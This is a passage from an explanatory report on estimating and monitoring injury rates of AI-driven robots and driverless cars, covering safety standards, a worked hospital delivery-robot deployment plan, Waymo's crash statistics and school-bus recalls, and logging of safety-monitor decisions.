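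The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, replaced the 2011 edition. Its first part covers the robot and its second covers the finished installation. It uses the performance levels of ISO 13849 to specify how reliable safety functions such as emergency stops must be. Those levels don't cover a model's dangerous decisions. ISO 10218 also excludes service robots in places open to the public, so it wouldn't apply to the hospital's fleet.

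ISO 25785-1, a draft standard, covers the safety of industrial mobile robots that must actively balance to stay stable, including legged ones. It doesn't provide a method for measuring an AI model's error rate. Manufacturers can't certify a robot against it until the final version is published.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, sets legal requirements for machine learning in machinery. An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. Machines with such behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space, people must be able to correct them at all times, and the system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions. The manufacturer must also assess risks and tell users about those that remain.

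The regulation sets no maximum probability of failure for the AI. It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning before sale, as many robot models do. A manufacturer could therefore comply with the law without estimating how many people its robots will injure per million deliveries.

The rules for driverless cars are similar in this respect. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires assessors to know ISO 21448, and German rules accept compliance with that standard as a state-of-the-art safety assessment. But the standard allows a purely qualitative evaluation of risk. A hospital that wants a numerical risk limit has to set one itself and ask the supplier for evidence that the system meets it.

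### Refuse, narrow or release in stages

The hospital has three ways to respond to its upper estimate of 1.2 injuries per million deliveries.

The hospital can refuse to deploy. This follows the rule it set, but would lead to more injuries if the porters really injure two people per million deliveries. Porters would then injure about 7.3 people a year, while the robots would injure at most 4.4. The robots would pass if the criterion were being at least as good as the existing system. Switching to that criterion now would be hard to defend, though, because the hospital would be doing so after seeing a result it didn't want.

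A temporary refusal makes more sense. The machine error is large because the engineers don't know how closely the simulated brakes match the real ones. If tests in an empty hall reduced that error from 0.3 to 0.05, the total would fall to 0.95 and the fleet would pass. The tests could also show that the brakes are worse than the engineers thought.

The hospital can instead narrow the operating domain. Suppose 5% of deliveries go to the children's ward, and these contribute 0.1 to the simulated rate and 0.25 to the surroundings error, because children run out of doorways unpredictably. Without the ward, the calculation becomes:

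**(1.2 − 0.1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.89 injuries per million deliveries**

The division by 0.95 is necessary because the remaining injuries are spread over fewer deliveries. Excluding the ward is enough only if it contributes more than 0.25 to the original rate of 1.2. Children also visit other parts of the hospital, so the engineers would have to check that the risk they subtract for the ward doesn't remain in the corridors. Porters would still have to make the ward's 182,500 deliveries a year, and they have accidents too.

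The upper estimate also leaves out injuries from the monitor's false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 1%, these would add one injury per million deliveries and put the fleet far over its target. At 0.1%, they would add 0.1 injuries per million, for a total of 0.99. The engineers would have to reach the 0.1% rate without making the monitor miss more real failures.

The third option is a staged release, starting with 20 robots. They would make 1,000 deliveries a day and, at a rate of 1.2 per million, injure someone about once every two years on average. But they would also produce evidence slowly:

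**3.0 million deliveries ÷ 1,000 a day = 3,000 days, or about eight years**

A small first stage therefore can't show that the fleet meets its target, but it can reveal a large mistake. If the repair had failed completely and the rate was still 51 injuries per million deliveries, 20 robots would have only a 1% chance of getting through 90 days without injuring anyone. If they did get through without an injury, the upper bound on the rate would be 33 per million.

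The hospital could then expand in steps, on condition that nobody has been injured:

| Stage | Robots | Days | Total deliveries | Upper bound per million if nobody is injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 90 | 90,000 | 33 |
| 2 | 60 | 90 | 360,000 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 200 | 264 | 3.0 million | 1.0 |

This plan takes 444 days instead of eight years, but most of the evidence comes from the last stage, when the whole fleet is already in service. If the true rate is 1.2 injuries per million deliveries, the robots will injure an average of 3.6 people over 3.0 million deliveries, however many robots are in each stage, unless the hospital stops early. Staging protects people mainly when the rate is much higher than expected. A fleet that injures ten people per million deliveries has a 41% chance of passing the first stage, but only a 3% chance of passing the first two.

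The hospital should decide in advance what it will do after an injury. Even a fleet that meets its target could injure someone by chance in the first 90 days, so one injury wouldn't prove the estimate wrong. The hospital should still stop the expansion until investigators find the cause, because the next stage would expose many more people to it.

With staging alone, the hospital would be using robots that it hasn't shown to meet its criterion. The best choice is to exclude the children's ward, reduce false alarms to 0.1%, and then start with 20 robots. The first two steps lower the upper estimate to 0.99, just inside the target of 1.0. If any of the assumptions is even modestly wrong, the real rate could be above the target, and the early stages would detect only a much larger error.

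## Checking the estimate after release

Once the robots are in service, the hospital can use data from every delivery to check the estimate that justified their release. It has to count deliveries, use the same definition of injury throughout, and update its upper bound as the data accumulate. It also has to decide beforehand which results will make it restrict or withdraw the fleet.

### One injury in 2 million deliveries

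Suppose the fleet expands in the planned stages and injures one person in its first 2 million deliveries, which take a little under a year. For one failure, the Poisson formula gives an upper bound of 4.7 injuries per 2 million deliveries, or about 2.4 per million.

This upper bound is more than twice the target, but it doesn't show that the fleet misses it. A fleet exactly at the target rate of one injury per million would still injure at least one person in 86% of periods this long. The matching lower bound is 0.03 per million, so the record is consistent with both a very safe fleet and an unacceptable one.

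If nobody else is hurt, the bound falls to the target after 4.7 million deliveries, or after 5.9 million if the hospital uses the sequential test that lets it check the record every day. It would take six injuries in the first 2 million deliveries to show, at 95% confidence, that the fleet misses its target.

### Triggers set before release

The hospital shouldn't wait for six injuries, so it needs triggers that act earlier:

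| Result in service | Response |
|---|---|
| One injury | Stop expanding until investigators find the cause |
| A second injury with the same cause | Remove robots from every area where that cause can occur |
| A sequential score of 20 for "ten injuries per million" against "one per million" | Stop the whole fleet |
| 100 near misses in a week | Return to the previous software and investigate |

The third trigger's score needs to restart at 1 after every software update. Harmless deliveries lower the score, and after a million of them it would be about 0.0001. If an update then made the fleet dangerous, six people would have to be injured in quick succession before the score reached 20. Restarting at 1 reduces that to two, though each restart also gives an acceptable fleet up to a 5% chance of being stopped unnecessarily.

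Near misses reveal a change much sooner than injuries do. If one delivery in 1,000 brings a robot within a second of a collision, as in the earlier example, the full fleet has about 70 near misses a week. At that rate, a week with 100 or more would occur about once in 40 years. If the rate doubled, the first week would almost certainly have at least 100. Doubling an injury rate of 0.5 per million deliveries adds fewer than two injuries a year, too few to distinguish from chance. But near misses give no warning of failures like the knocked camera.

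Regulators also act before anyone is hurt. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from state freeways. Three of the taxis had driven into closed construction zones, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from this fault.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

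Waymo has the largest public record of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
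| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo plots its confidence intervals as error bars. The intervals in the table are recalculated from the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages (about 3, 80 and 183) and treat the human rates as exact. The first interval is the widest because it depends on only about three crashes.

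Results for single cities can look stronger than they are. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about two such crashes over that distance, with about a 15% chance of having none. The zero-failure upper bound for Atlanta is 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22.

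The reduction also varies by type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they were in 15. They would have been in 169 front-to-rear injury crashes, and were in 88. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a car has few ways to avoid being hit from behind.

In a September 2026 post, Waymo calls the data "unequivocal" and claims that "at least 841 people" avoided injury. That figure is the estimated number of injury crashes prevented, assuming one injured person per crash. "At least" is too strong, because the estimate depends on how many human crashes go unreported.

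### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used the crash reports that companies must send to the federal regulator, NHTSA. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts that no human driver would report.

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that weren't crashes and those that happened off public roads or during manual driving. For each of the remaining 736, they read the written account and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159.

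Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This is 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate of crashes with a known injury was 81% lower.

The judgements are subjective, and Teoh and colleagues checked them against signs of police involvement in the reports. They found such signs in 16% of the "no" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases, and concluded that their count was cautious. But applying these percentages to the number of cases in each group gives about 180 crashes with signs of police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. If Waymo's crash rate were raised in the same proportion, it would still be 64% below the human rate.

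Austin was the only city where Waymo did worse, with 3.60 crashes per million miles against 3.48. Waymo's rate is based on two crashes in a little over half a million miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 13. Neither crash caused a known injury. Waymo's own figures for Austin now cover 21 million miles and show 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The earlier sample was too small to show a difference in either direction, so the two results don't conflict.

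### Disputes over the human benchmark

NHTSA estimates that about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Waymo therefore raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to include them, while Teoh and colleagues leave that rate unchanged and exclude Waymo's minor crashes. Without Waymo's adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

Location makes a bigger difference. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the Institute's is 1.27. Unreported crashes explain only a small part of this gap. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and have more crashes, whereas the Institute averages over the whole urban area. Waymo's adjustment is reasonable because a taxi in a crowded centre should be compared with other cars there, but it makes the result depend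 heavily on a statistical model.

Even with the figures least favourable to Waymo, its own rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 55% below the Institute's human rate of 1.49. This is a rough check, because the two rates cover different years and mixes of cities. The size of the reduction is therefore open to dispute, but there is much less doubt that Waymo's rate is lower.

Critics can also object that the average human driver is too easy a standard, because it includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating this average doesn't make a car "safe". Insurance claims allow a stricter comparison with newer cars, which have better safety equipment. According to Waymo, a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than the newest human-driven cars and 92% fewer than human-driven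 cars overall.

Empty cars lower the injury count too. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the Institute's sample, and 25 of those 31 crashes caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes involving occupied Waymo cars. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes.

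### What the mileage shows about deaths

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 275 million miles without a death would show a death rate below that of US drivers. Waymo's cars have driven almost that far, but the calculation applies only if there were no deaths and the system didn't change during those miles.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so the figures imply at most about three fatal crashes. At the rate the Institute found for human drivers on similar roads, cars would be in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. A system as safe as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time and none about 0.25% of the time. The record would therefore be weak evidence that Waymo has a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers if all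 three crashes were fatal, and strong evidence if none were.

The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little to compare.

### Old evidence after a software update

Waymo's 271 million miles include driving by every version of its software. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and notes that safety researchers often pool several makers' versions of a technology. The pooled miles are useful for estimating how many crashes the cars have prevented so far, but they are a poor guide to whether the latest version is safe.

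The fleet is now large enough for a partial answer. According to Waymo, it had driven 220.6 million miles by March 2026, so it added about 51 million in the three months up to then. Over those 51 million miles, human drivers would have about 190 injury crashes, which is plenty for a separate comparison, but only about 11 serious ones.

After an update to its robots' model, the hospital can sort its old evidence by what the update changed:

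| Old evidence | Still valid? |
|---|---|
| How often floors are wet and people step out | Yes, unless people respond to the robots' new behaviour |
| How well the brakes and relays work | Yes |
| How often the model proposes a dangerous motion | No |
| How often the filter misses a dangerous motion | Only if the new model's dangerous motions resemble the old ones |
| The monitor's alarm threshold | No, if the monitor reads the model's internal features |

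The hospital can apply the old fleet's whole injury record to the updated fleet only if it can argue that the update made nothing worse. Suppose it was 95% confident that the old fleet met the target, and is 90% confident that the update didn't raise the injury rate. The remaining doubts of 5% and 10% can add up to 15%, so its confidence that the updated fleet meets the target may be as low as 85%. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work that makes such arguments within conservative Bayesian inference, for example by assuming that a change is an improvement, which itself needs evidence.

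### Waymo and the school buses

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after learning that a Waymo car had stopped for a school bus and then driven around it, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by that July.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces the fault to an update. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. In some cars that had stopped for a school bus, the software then determined that the car was blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. This behaviour couldn't have appeared in the earlier 100 million miles, because it began with the new release.

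Waymo identified the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It reported 12 citations and no collisions.

The Austin school district had recorded 19 cases by then. Five came after Waymo had told the district that updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. Some of the cars in those five cases may not yet have had the new software. On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up times, as the district had requested, and whether it had a suitable fix (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

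Cars with the new software also passed school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

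In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the repair was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the regulator's filing.

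The repair didn't stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses. Koopman had already judged, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, that the recall failed to solve the problem fully. The repair may still have reduced the rate of incidents, even though most of them happened after it, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period since then is much longer. Suppose NHTSA counted incidents over two school months before the repair and eight after it, with the same number of bus encounters each month. If the repair cut the monthly number of incidents by 70%, more than half of the total would still come after it.

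Settling the matter would require knowing how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus before and after the update, and what caused each incident. The January case suggests that the update could have fixed the fault it was described as fixing while cars kept passing stopped buses for another reason. A regulator should therefore judge the repair by whether cars still pass stopped buses, and use the cause of each incident to decide what to repair next.

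Waymo recalled its cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November 2026 it issued another recall, covering all 4,488 of its cars, because some had entered closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

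### Training on rare failures

When a robot fails in a rare situation, engineers can add that situation to the model's training data. One recording among millions of ordinary ones has little effect on the model, so they repeat it, give it extra weight or generate variations of it in a simulator. They then retrain the model and replay the original situation to see whether the model still fails.

The replay is a necessary check, but it can't prove that the repair worked. Suppose the hospital has 40 recordings of a child running out of a doorway and trains the model on all of them. If the robot then stops in all 40 replays, it may have learned to watch for children in doorways, or it may have learned to recognise only those 40 scenes.

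The hospital could train on 30 recordings and keep ten for testing. The ten should come from other corridors and days, because two recordings from the same afternoon may be nearly identical. Even if the robot stops in all ten, the upper bound on its failure rate in such encounters is 26%. Getting the bound below 1% takes about 300 new encounters, most of which the hospital would have to stage with dummies. If engineers then train on any failures from that test, they need new encounters for the next test. In its recall report, Waymo mentions "successful validation" of the school bus update but doesn't say which cases the engineers used.

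Giving rare cases extra weight in training can also make ordinary behaviour worse. A model trained on too many examples of running children may stop at every open doorway. As with the monitor's false alarms, unnecessary stops in 1% of deliveries would add one injury per million deliveries. The hospital therefore also has to repeat its ordinary tests.

The final test is performance in service, which takes a long time to measure when failures are rare. If the old model failed in a doorway once every 100,000 deliveries, the full fleet must run for 30 days without such a failure to show that the rate has fallen at all, and for 300 days without one to show that it has fallen tenfold.

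A month without injuries after a repair is also weak evidence that the repair worked, because the injuries that prompted it may have been bad luck. Suppose a fleet that averages one injury per million deliveries has three injuries in a month by chance, and engineers respond with a repair that does nothing. The next month would still pass without an injury 74% of the time.

### What coarse logs leave out

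Most of these checks need a log that records more than "failure" or "no failure". Salako and Muhammad describe such a log for a driverless car's safety monitor. Each entry would cover one decision and record the software version, the sensor data and the conditions, such as a dry urban road by day within a certain range of speeds.

Analysts also have to establish what the right decision was. If the monitor let the car continue, later data usually show whether that was safe. If the monitor braked, the braking may have removed the danger, so a safe outcome doesn't show that it was unnecessary. Analysts then have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on their simulation.

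In one of the paper's examples, a log of 50,000 decisions made under the same conditions contains two false alarms and two missed dangers. The two missed dangers give an upper bound of 126 per million decisions. A coarse log of the same period would record only the total of four failures. An assessor who assumed the worst, that all four were missed dangers, would get a higher bound of 183 per million. As with the false alarms and missed dangers discussed earlier, a treatment of coarse data can still be too optimistic even when it looks cautious.

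Public records have similar gaps. The federal crash reports don't clearly show whether a remote worker was steering the car or only giving advice, and companies black out parts of the written accounts. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require monthly mileage data for each location and type of operation. The president of IIHS warned that the current system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS, 2026).

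Even a complete incident count is of little use without the matching exposure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million miles for self-driving cars. The incidents come from several jurisdictions but the miles only from California, as the paper acknowledges, so the result isn't a true rate for California or for the jurisdictions combined.

### Robots outside road traffic

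Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Other driverless-car companies release little or none, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the types of crashes each company's cars have, but this can't show whether the cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

The federal reporting order covers vehicles on public roads and doesn't require makers of hospital robots or factory humanoids to report anything. Workplace accident records describe some injuries involving robots, but they don't show how many hours robots spent near people, so they aren't enough to calculate an injury rate.

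A comparison like Waymo's would need injury counts, a measure of exposure and a human benchmark, such as the injury rate of porters who push trolleys along the same corridors. It would also need much more use than small pilots provide. If none of the Moscow pilot's roughly 4,500 deliveries injured anyone, the upper bound on the injury rate would still be about 670 per million deliveries, far above the invented hospital's target of one per million.
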